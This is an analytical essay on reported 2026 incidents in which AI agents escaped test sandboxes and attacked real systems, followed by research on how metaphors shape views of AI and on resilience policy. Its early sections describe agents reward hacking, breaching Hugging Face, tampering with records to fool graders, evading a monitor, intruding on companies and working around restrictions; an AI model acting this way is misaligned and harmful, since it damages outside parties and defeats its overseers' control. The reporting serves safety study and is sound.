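OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run didn't need to stop. When the shared server crashed on 4 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. The company rebuilt the server, blocked the routes the agents had used, and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet by another route. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began.

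OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. It also found that training had rewarded similar shortcuts. For example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden software library broke into where the library was stored, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

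### Four intrusions by Claude

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August it found a fourth that the search had missed. All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but an outside company's misconfigured test environment had left a connection open. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits.

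In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. The model planned to publish a malicious software package and wait for its fictional target to install it. After many attempts, it uploaded the package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems, probably all run by security companies that scan new packages, installed it. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a company's live database.

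Mythos 5 kept describing the internet around it as a simulation. When researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified it as real only about 1% of the time. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

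Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user records and deleted a user's account. In replays, further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model still interacted with the company's systems about two-thirds of the time. A banner forbidding access reduced this to 23%, nearly all of it reading rather than tampering, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

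The other two models had lost their assigned targets. An internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model then broke into an unrelated system. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times in all to abandon the task, but the command to quit didn't work, and it ended up breaking into an outside system. Anthropic found this January intrusion about seven months later. A working way to quit might have prevented both intrusions. When researchers added one in replays, the research model always gave up within four turns of losing its target.

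Anthropic changed its explanation after studying the incidents more closely. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. In September it said it shouldn't have relied so heavily on Claude's own account of its beliefs. It now blames recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they had done.

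On 9 October Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam, but the police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

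### Three readings of the same events

| Incidents | Force reading | Mind reading | Product reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A shared server let agents out of their sandboxes | Agents knew the attack was outside their task and joined in | OpenAI's test contained impossible tasks, and the company resumed it after an earlier break-in |
| Claude's four intrusions | A test environment had an open internet connection | Models explained away evidence or assumed they had permission | Anthropic ran hacking tests without its usual safeguards and an outside company misconfigured them |
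| Actions on real websites | Restrictions failed to hold | Claude worked around them | Anthropic let models under test use the live internet |

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, calls the Hugging Face attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and draws the same lesson from Anthropic's cases. This reading treats AI as a force to be contained, and it explains why four different Claude models did harm in tests from the same supplier. Anthropic agrees that none of the four intrusions would have happened if the supplier had isolated the tests properly.

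But the force reading doesn't explain why OpenAI's repairs failed so quickly. Agents were back on the internet less than 48 hours after the rebuilt server came online. They had looked for another weak point, as an opponent would, so OpenAI needed worst-case planning even though the agents were after a test score and had no particular wish to harm Hugging Face. The force reading also doesn't explain why a banner stopped most of Opus 4.7's attacks, since natural forces don't respond to written messages.

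Not every case involved a broken barrier. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published in August, mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

Failure rates are harder to use when nobody knows whether the failures are independent. The research model stopped its attack within ten actions in 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If its decisions were closely linked, it might continue the attack indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

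Seeing a model as a mind explains why permission mattered to Opus 4.7. It also explains why one of Anthropic's monitors failed. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. People who see a model as a mind should therefore be careful about believing its account of itself.

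However, describing a model as a mind can make it seem more single-minded than it is. Researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the task into Mythos 5's transcript. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time if the reminder came just before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A person with a settled attitude to the rule would respond the same way in both cases.

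The product reading highlights decisions that are background in the other readings. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic's safety tests showed only a small difference between them, and employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, so the company chose that one. It now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

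The same experiment shows that the product and mind readings are closely connected, because training decisions shape how a model behaves when its task goes wrong. Fareed Zakaria's warning about persistent machines, which Common Dreams quotes, came from the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had trained its agents to be persistent, collaborative and resourceful, and they used all of these qualities in the attack. But knowing who made the training decisions, or who is legally liable for them, doesn't explain exactly how training produced the fault. Anthropic, for example, looked for a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and couldn't find one.

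### Christiano's comparison with a takeover

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training models on human feedback, used the Hugging Face attack as a warning in the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens in the world, and a person trying to stop them is as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. He sees a high risk of this within three years. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance at roughly even, although he says that no quantitative model supports any particular number.

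Christiano's argument starts with the reward hacking that training can encourage. It doesn't require a conscious machine that hates people, as Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) explains in its report on the opening lecture. At Hugging Face, agents trying to cheat on a test escaped their isolation, organised themselves and seized control of other people's computers. According to the summary published with Christiano's lectures, this was almost the course an attempted takeover would follow. The main differences were that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

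Some experimental evidence supports the link between cheating and attacks. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face case. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat carried it out in 38% of runs.

Agents tampered with the records of their actions, but OpenAI found that they were trying to deceive the automated grader and saw little evidence that they were trying to thwart human reviewers. Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, to help others cheat. A simple desire for a high score doesn't explain this, but the teamwork training OpenAI gave them might.

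However, the attack was a poor test of whether the agents would fight back against people. OpenAI didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so its staff weren't trying to stop it, and many of the runs had already ended by 12 July. Agents determined to get a passing score could start treating people as obstacles once people get in their way.

Critics worry that dramatic accounts of AI agents distract from their makers' decisions. The Contrarian has made this complaint about general discussions of AI's intentions. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* objects that neither company's models would have hacked anyone without prompting. That is true, although the companies had asked for attacks on fictional or isolated targets and the models attacked real ones. Christiano blames the makers' training methods and thinks they should probably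 slow down, so his account doesn't excuse them either. But people thinking about a future takeover may pay too little attention to the ordinary decision of 27 June, when OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test but let it continue.

### Missing denominators

These cases prove that such behaviour is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. According to TechSpot, the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July spanned six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic searched. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing as serious beyond the four known incidents, which spanned seven runs, or about one for every 69 million transcripts. Yet when Anthropic simulated a misconfigured exercise that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs.

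The rate therefore depends heavily on how many runs gave the model both an opportunity and a reason to do harm, and Anthropic doesn't know how often those conditions arise in ordinary use. The 82% is probably too high even for similar exercises, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also wrote that at least part of its surroundings was fake, which was correct because the runs were simulated. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in about a third of runs.

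Conditions in the real incidents were unusual too. The companies had told the models to hack something, removed their normal safeguards and, in many cases, left them with no honest way to succeed. OpenAI found that agents could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task when it gave them the instructions and software from its public products. That is reassuring for customers, but less so for research inside the company, where experimental models may run without these protections. The behaviour also occurs outside hacking exercises. In simulated software and data-engineering tasks that the model couldn't complete within its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out about 60% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 never did.

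Outsiders also depend on what companies decide to reveal. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. Their agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

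Lists of disclosed incidents can mislead, mainly because a company that never searches its records has nothing to disclose. A short list may only mean that the company didn't look. Some people also suspect that disclosure is a form of advertising. An analyst at Constellation Research parodied Anthropic's July announcement as a boast: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." A company may well benefit from showing how capable its models are, but Anthropic's admission that it chose the wrong version of Mythos 5 is poor publicity.

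This is especially true of near misses. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. No email left the company, so no victim could raise the alarm, and outsiders learned of the scripts only because OpenAI found them and chose to disclose them.

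## How metaphors change what people believe and support

A newspaper could accurately describe the attack on Hugging Face as a leak, a crime or a product failure. In the standard test of whether such a choice changes what readers want done, psychologists give randomly chosen groups the same facts in different words, then ask everyone to choose a policy. Because the groups are random, a difference between them that is too large to be luck must come from the wording. A change in judgement caused by how the same facts are described is called a framing effect.

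### Crime as a beast or a virus

The main dispute began with experiments about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about a fictional city, Addison, where murders had risen from 330 a year to more than 500. Half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. All of them then wrote what Addison should do. In the beast group, 74% mainly recommended enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% in the virus group. The others preferred social reforms, such as better schools.

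In a second experiment, with 253 Americans recruited online, the two texts differed by only one word, and the gap was still 71% to 54%. Many participants had asked only for more police, so the researchers sorted these answers using a question about what police officers are for. The gap then widened to 59% against 37%. In a third test, 40% of the beast group wanted to investigate the police or prisons before giving advice, compared with 22% of the virus group. Few people noticed the metaphor's influence. Nearly all picked another part of the text as the one that had mattered most to them, usually the crime statistics.

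The metaphor had no effect when participants thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a text containing neither word, or when the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret everything after it. They also pointed out that the metaphor shifted answers by about 20 percentage points, while Republicans' answers differed from everyone else's by only 8.

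Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four similar experiments and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. They took their list of five policies from the original study's sequel, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, which had reported an effect even on people who couldn't remember the metaphor. They added a version without a metaphor, "Crime is a problem", and tried removing phrases that might reinforce either metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened".

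Their first three experiments had about 250 participants each, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one, so they ran a fourth with 1,026. In the first two, they also asked participants for their opinions before the reading. These participants favoured enforcement more after reading about rising crime, and the shift was about the same whichever version they read.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that one of the five policies had changed in meaning. In 2011, people had rated neighbourhood watch programmes as slightly closer to enforcement than to reform. By 2014, a new group of 242 people rated them closer to reform. The researchers reclassified the policy and combined the largest of the four experiments with a new one of their own. Under the new classification, 34.0% of beast readers chose enforcement,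 compared with 29.6% of virus readers. Under the old one, the same data showed virus readers choosing enforcement more often. The new ratings are a good reason to reclassify the policy, but the result is fragile because its direction depends on how that one policy is classified.

They then ran a cleaner test in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and better schooling. In the beast group 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. The researchers counted the answers that matched the metaphor and found that chance alone would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time. Comparing the two percentages directly gives about 8%. If the effect is real, it is less than half as large as in 2011. It is also smaller than the gap between the parties, whereas in 2011 it was larger. This time 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols.

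### The average of 91 studies

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies of political metaphors, with 34,783 participants in total, so its results depend less on any one disputed experiment. It included only studies that tested a version without the metaphor, which excluded the 2011 crime experiments but not the four that found no effect.

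On average, metaphors moved people's views by 0.11 standard deviations in the direction the metaphor suggested. If half the readers of a plain text supported a policy, an effect of this size would raise support to about 54%. The effect on beliefs, such as who is to blame or how serious a threat is, was larger, at 0.29, which would raise 50% to about 61%. The effect on attitudes, such as support for a policy, was 0.10, and there was no reliable effect on intentions, such as whether to vote. If AI is typical, metaphors will change people's beliefs about it more than their support for policies.

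Brugman and colleagues also separated metaphorical words from metaphorical ideas. A journalist who reports only who is ahead in an election treats it as a race, even without using the word "race". Metaphorical ideas had an effect of 0.22, and words alone only 0.04. A politician who once calls AI a hurricane will therefore probably change very little, while an article that discusses AI entirely in terms of forecasts and shelters might change more. But an article about who is winning an election also contains different information from one about the candidates' policies, so some of the larger effect may come from the facts rather than the metaphor.

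Even 0.11 may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that researchers have left disappointing results unpublished. Studies in journals averaged 0.13 and those published elsewhere 0.05, although that difference could be due to chance.

People often describe economic trouble as a storm. Brugman and colleagues explain that one theory of metaphor predicts this will make the trouble seem beyond anyone's control, while calling it a disease will suggest that politicians could cure it. They do not present this prediction as a finding. Critics of the force framing of AI fear a similar effect. But comparisons with nature can also reassure. One study in the collection described geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as a natural phenomenon, which was meant to make it seem ordinary and acceptable. The effect of comparing AI to nature might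 therefore depend on what the reader pictures, such as a hurricane or a forest.

### Markets that climb and markets that drop

The closest experiment to a comparison of mind and force metaphors comes from finance. In *Metaphors and the market*, Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006) studied two kinds of metaphor in stock market commentary. Agent metaphors describe price changes as deliberate actions, and object metaphors describe them as movements of lifeless things. Columbia Business School, where two of the researchers taught, illustrates agent metaphors with a commentator saying that the Dow "fought its way upward". A commentator using object metaphors might say that it dropped.

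Students looked at price graphs with commentary that used either agent metaphors, object metaphors or no metaphors. Those who read the agent version were more likely to expect the trend to continue. They may have applied what they knew about people, since someone who has struggled halfway up a hill probably intends to reach the top.

Critics of the force framing worry that it makes the advance of AI seem unstoppable, but the mind framing might also lead people to expect more of the same. The language of will and effort had this effect in the market experiment, and it might similarly lead readers to expect a model that has misbehaved once to keep trying. A framing effect is an error only when the words add nothing to the facts. Share prices have no intentions, so the agent metaphors gave investors no useful information. But if a model does choose its actions for their effects, calling it an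 agent is accurate, and readers are right to expect persistence.

Morris has pointed out that something moving downhill could be a rolling rock, but that for early humans something moving uphill was probably alive. His team therefore also expected commentators to use more agent metaphors on days when prices rose. If people choose metaphors this way, a metaphor can result from what someone has seen as well as influence what they believe, which makes surveys of metaphors hard to interpret.

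### What Americans compare AI to

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these surveys, asked Americans to finish the sentence "AI is like…" in 12 monthly rounds of about 1,000 people each, between May 2023 and August 2024. The researchers discarded unusable answers, including 276 that appeared to be written by ChatGPT, and kept 11,790. Software grouped these by meaning into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20.

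The most common comparisons were with a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, and with a brain, at 10% each. Next came a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). None of the 20 categories was a storm or other natural hazard. The closest were a force that will shape the future (5%), a living thing such as a plant that might grow beyond human control (2%), and an unexplored place such as the ocean (2%). People who chose the ocean tended to write about discovery and wonder. But the question was about how AI works, and many participants were probably thinking of chatbots, so the survey is a poor guide to how they would describe a superintelligence.

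Over the period, people compared AI more often with teachers, friends and assistants, and less often with computers and search engines. The share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34%, and their average warmth rose by 41%, while their average competence fell by 8%. Cheng and colleagues measured how human a metaphor sounded by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". They scored warmth and competence by comparing each answer with lists of words that people associate with those qualities.

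These scores are crude for individual answers. The method rated "It grinds my gears" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Such mistakes may cancel out over a thousand answers a month, so the trends are more believable than any single score.

People's age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI, together with the date of the survey, explained 12% of the variation in how much they trusted AI. Adding their metaphors and the three scores raised this to 21%. The same additions raised the figure for willingness to use AI from 10% to 18%. People who called AI a brain or a god trusted it more than others did, and those who called it a thief trusted it less, though only 57 people used that metaphor.

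Cheng and colleagues accept that they can't infer causes from these figures. People may compare AI to a friend because they already trust it, and good experiences with a chatbot could produce both the trust and the metaphor. Participants also gave their metaphor before they answered the questions about trust, so having just written "thief" may have led some of them to report less trust. The researchers still suggest that it may be more accurate to think of AI as a tool than as a genie or a god, partly to prevent unwarranted trust. Accuracy is a good reason to change a metaphor, but it would take an experiment to show whether the change would also reduce trust.

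### Words that suggest a mind

Metaphors are only one way to make AI sound human. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review research on attributing human qualities to other things. They sort 21 concerns about it into five groups, covering people's knowledge, their emotions, their control over their own lives, moral norms, and society and its institutions. For example, someone who treats a chatbot as a friend or a trusted expert may act on its advice as if it came from a person with real understanding.

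Grammar may add to the problem. In the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", ChatGPT is in the position of a speaker, so readers may assume it has the intentions that speakers usually have. More careful wording can only partly solve this. In a classic experiment, people who watched triangles and circles move around a screen saw a story of pursuit, fear and escape. Freire and colleagues believe that fluent text creates a similar illusion, which they call "linguistic pareidolia" after the tendency to see faces in clouds. The illusion may persist even when people know that a computer wrote the text. If so, a journalist who replaces "says" with "outputs" will do little to dispel it for readers who talk to the model every day.

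Their article is a narrative review, so it collects possible harms without measuring how common they are. They accept some words for what minds do, and they want researchers to assess each capacity separately. They use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while its objectives stay grounded in human design. The term fits today's office software well, but applying it to a superintelligence assumes that the objectives would still be the ones people chose, which is the main question.

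In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that many AI terms have an impressive everyday meaning and a modest technical one. "Alignment" suggests moral harmony between AI and humanity, but in practice it often means training a model on a narrow stand-in for human values. "Hallucination" suggests a mind that misperceives the world, when the model has only produced a likely string of words that happens to be false. A company can profit from the impressive meaning and fall back on the modest one when someone objects. They call this "glosslighting" and say it can happen without any intention to deceive, because the incentives reward it. John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" itself in 1955 for a summer workshop, partly to attract money and partly to distinguish his approach from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics.

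By reading texts closely, LaCroix and colleagues can show that a word has two meanings and that someone stands to gain from the confusion, but not that readers are confused or that investors pay more as a result. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, compares research that interprets metaphors in political texts with research that measures people's responses. The metaphors in the interpretive research were typically more negative and more extreme. Scholars who work from the most vivid examples may therefore overestimate the effects of everyday language, while experimenters who test mild wording may miss the effects of vivid language.

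### How an analogy enters policy and law

A metaphor that barely affects the average reader can still matter a great deal if it influences an engineer, a minister or a judge. LawAI's review of analogies for AI describes how they can affect what engineers invent, how scholars study the results, which problems reach lawmakers, which remedies lawmakers consider, and how courts apply the law. The 55 analogies it collects include a mind, an alien, a weapon and a product, but no storm or other natural disaster.

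Soviet computing is an example of the first. In the early 1950s an anti-American campaign condemned cybernetics as a "bourgeois pseudoscience", and Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected comparisons between people and machines. Soviet scientists came to regard computers as "tools to think with", and concentrated on managing large, complex systems. The Soviet Academy of Sciences didn't recognise the label "AI" until 1987. Meanwhile, the United States was spending $1 billion on a programme to build "machines that think". The tool metaphor and the mind metaphor seem to have led to different research. But the same campaign also attacked genetics and linguistics, so political pressure may have mattered more than the metaphor, and we can't observe what Soviet scientists would have done if the philosophers had accepted the comparison.

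In court, accepting an analogy can mean accepting a legal conclusion. Plaintiffs who sued the makers of image generators such as Midjourney for copyright infringement called the systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their training images. Others answered that the systems store no such copies, and compared them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. If the second comparison is accepted, copyright law either doesn't cover the training or permits it as fair use. LawAI explains that courts rely on analogies partly because extending an existing rule is easier than reopening arguments about first principles. But judges have an advantage over the participants in most framing experiments, because each side has a reason to attack the other's comparison and experts can investigate whether a model stores copies of pictures.

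Analogies can also supply ready-made policies. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Proposals in these works include controls on advanced chips modelled on those for bomb-making material, and a version of mutual assured destruction in which rival states would deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence by being able to attack each other's AI infrastructure. Critics object that AI has far more uses than a bomb, is harder to detect, and comes largely from private companies.

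Hatz responds that a comparison can be useful even where it fails. After the Second World War, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under international control. One work in the review concludes that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Anyone drafting an AI treaty can learn from this without believing that AI resembles uranium. An analogy is less likely to mislead analysts when they use it to raise questions, as here, than when they use it to settle an argument.

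The review covers only works that explicitly drew on the nuclear case and made recommendations for AI. It therefore can't show how many analysts looked at nuclear history and found nothing useful, or whether any government followed the advice. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons directs attention to rival states, because a nuclear weapon doesn't choose its own target. The comparison is much less useful for understanding an AI that acts against its owner's wishes.

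### An experiment on hurricanes, minds and products

The experiments above tested metaphors for crime, markets and politics, but none compared the three descriptions of advanced AI. Researchers could do this with a simple experiment in which four randomly chosen groups read about the same incident, such as an AI agent deleting a company's backups. One version would compare the agent to a hurricane, another to a foreign power, and a third to a faulty product, while the fourth would make no comparison. The comparison should appear in the first sentence and continue throughout the text, but the facts must be the same in every version.

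Participants would then say who was to blame, whether anyone could have prevented the harm, and how they would divide a budget between backups, better model training, and inspecting the companies that sell the models. They would also say whether they supported a halt to more powerful models. A separate group should decide in advance which policies suit which description, to avoid a later dispute about what a choice meant, like the one over neighbourhood watches.

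The experiment would need about 1,300 people in each of its four groups, or 5,200 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11 between two groups. Researchers could add a fifth group that reads two rival comparisons, since people who follow the public debate will hear more than one. They could also question everyone again a month later, because an effect that fades within days would matter little to legislation that takes years.

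The hurricane group will blame the companies less and see less point in a halt if critics of the force framing are right, and will spend more on backups if its defenders are right. Both could be right, in which case people would be better prepared for an accident but less likely to ask who caused it.

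## Protective structures: the record with natural hazards and the limits with AI

Comparing AI to a hurricane might persuade people to spend more on protection, but the money would be well spent only if the protection worked. Against natural hazards it often has. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Over the following decades the country set up a warning system, trained volunteers to carry the warnings from village to village, and built concrete shelters along the coast. A cyclone in 1991, when there were still too few shelters, killed about 140,000. Cyclone Sidr, which was about as strong, killed about 3,400 in 2007. Deaths had fallen by almost 99% since 1970 without anyone weakening the cyclones themselves. A mangrove forest near where Sidr came ashore absorbed part of its surge, so the warnings and shelters don't account for the whole fall, but it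 is hard to explain one that large without them.

### How a town prepares for floods

Engineers planning flood protection start with the highest water level recorded in each past year and use these records to estimate how often the river will exceed a given height. They express this as a return period, the average number of years between floods at least that high. The 100-year flood is the level that the river has a 1% chance of reaching in any one year. That chance is still 1% the year after such a flood, although the name leads some people to think that a town that has just flooded is safe for the next 99 years.

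The chance of at least one such flood in 30 years, the length of a typical American mortgage, is about 26%, the same as for a 1% storm. To get that chance below 5%, the town would have to build for roughly the 585-year flood.

The town then chooses a design standard, the worst flood its defences must hold back, and builds levees high enough to meet it. It adds a margin, often about a metre, for waves and errors in the estimate. Building codes require the ground floors of new houses to be above the expected water level, and inspectors check that builders comply. A worse flood will eventually come, so the town also needs river gauges upstream to give people time to leave, and insurance to pay for rebuilding. After each flood, engineers add the new measurement to the record and revise the standard.

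These calculations assume a stable process. If a warmer climate raises the yearly chance steadily from 1% to 3% over the 30 years, the chance of at least one flood is about 45% rather than 26%. They also require a lot of data. A 50-year record has a 60% chance of containing no 100-year flood, so engineers have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

Catastrophic AI failures meet neither condition. The process isn't stable, because developers release new models every few months, and there is no record of past catastrophes. People have used AI chatbots on a large scale for about four years without a catastrophe, but that is too short a period to rule out even a high annual risk. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 53% every year, there would still have been a 5% chance of four years without one.

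Protection can also increase how much there is to lose. Suppose a floodplain holds property worth 100 and has a 4% chance of flooding in any year, so the expected loss is 4 a year. A levee cuts the chance to 1%. The land behind it now looks safe, so people build there until the property is worth 500. The expected loss rises to 5 a year, and it now comes in rarer but much larger disasters. Geographers call this the levee effect. In New Orleans, levees and drainage encouraged people to settle on low-lying land. When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, levees and floodwalls failed in about 50 places, and about 80% of the city flooded. Some floodwalls collapsed before the water reached the height they were designed to hold.

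The hacking tests of 2026 had a similar weakness, because once the isolation failed, little remained to stop the models from attacking real organisations.

### Preparing for ordinary AI accidents

Smaller AI failures do leave a record. They are the main subject of *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND. Jackson borrows the idea of a "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw and faster than anyone can respond, so some accidents will happen however good the safety devices are. Companies are now adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to such systems, so Jackson expects a steady run of damaging incidents, some costing millions of dollars and others billions. Many companies are not ready for them. In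 a survey of firms already using AI, only one in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

Jackson compares AI risk to fire. A fire can spread from one untended campfire across a dry forest, or begin as a large blaze at a factory. It can't be persuaded any more than a hurricane can, but someone is often to blame for it, so the comparison leaves more room for asking who was careless.

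Jackson presents safety as an advantage in the AI race, though people usually discuss it as something that slows a country down, because what matters in the long run is the benefit left over after accidents. Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to each of two countries. One adopts it two years earlier but loses 40 a year to accidents, while the other loses only 20. After *t* years the early adopter has gained 60*t* and the later one 80(*t* − 2), so the later one catches up after eight years. This assumes that accidents mostly harm the country that causes them. Jackson expects some to spread through supply chains and infrastructure, in which case a country might need resilience just to survive.

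*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) recommends making resilience the central goal of AI policy, partly because experts disagree so much about how fast AI will advance. *Infinite Potential*, also from RAND, describes seven two-hour games in which players acting as American policymakers responded as China exploited unrest about AI and then attacked AI infrastructure. The players found that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be inadequate, and they struggled to work out who was behind the campaign in time to act. State and local officials might have to respond first, without clear communication from federal agencies. Games like these can reveal gaps in a plan, but they provide no evidence about what a real AI would do, because the designers decide that in advance.

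AI companies are planning for a disaster too. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios story reprinted by Ya Libnan, describes executives who expect a major incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Their planning focuses on the political revolt that would follow and on educating members of Congress beforehand. This may lead to better laws, but unlike building a levee, it mainly prepares for the aftermath of a disaster rather than limiting the damage.

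Good protection usually has several layers. Transformer's *The quest to build better defenses for AI risks* compares them to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. If each of three layers stops 90% of attacks, and the layers fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets through. One layer might be a laboratory that sequences viruses in waste water to detect a new disease early. Defenders can add layers against scams and minor cyberattacks as they see the harm, but waiting to see the harm from an engineered pandemic could be disastrous. They therefore have to build defenses against a pandemic without the kind of records that flood engineers start with.

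### Limiting what AI can do

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most detailed programme for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI capabilities to keep growing, but argue that capability leads to disaster only if AI systems also acquire a great deal of power. They would concentrate on preventing that, whereas people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume it will get that power and try to make sure it has good goals.

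Their methods come largely from engineering and computer security. An agent should have access only to what its task requires, and people should be able to undo what it does. Either rule would have saved the company's backups in the hypothetical case. Circuit breakers can stop a system that crosses a safety threshold, and simpler, more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that having a person approve every action would work well. They expect the person to start approving actions without reviewing them, or the company to lose business to a less careful competitor.

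Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience because nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. AI risk has neither a useful record of similar events nor a precise model. They therefore argue that governments should prefer policies that would help under many different assumptions, such as protecting democracy and the free press, building technical expertise in government, and providing early warnings, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

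Narayanan and Kapoor are less certain about promoting competition, releasing open models and having several regulators instead of one. These policies would spread defensive tools and avoid dependence on a single company or agency, but they might also make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. That advice suits open models poorly, because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it, and it conflicts with their own preference for reversible actions.

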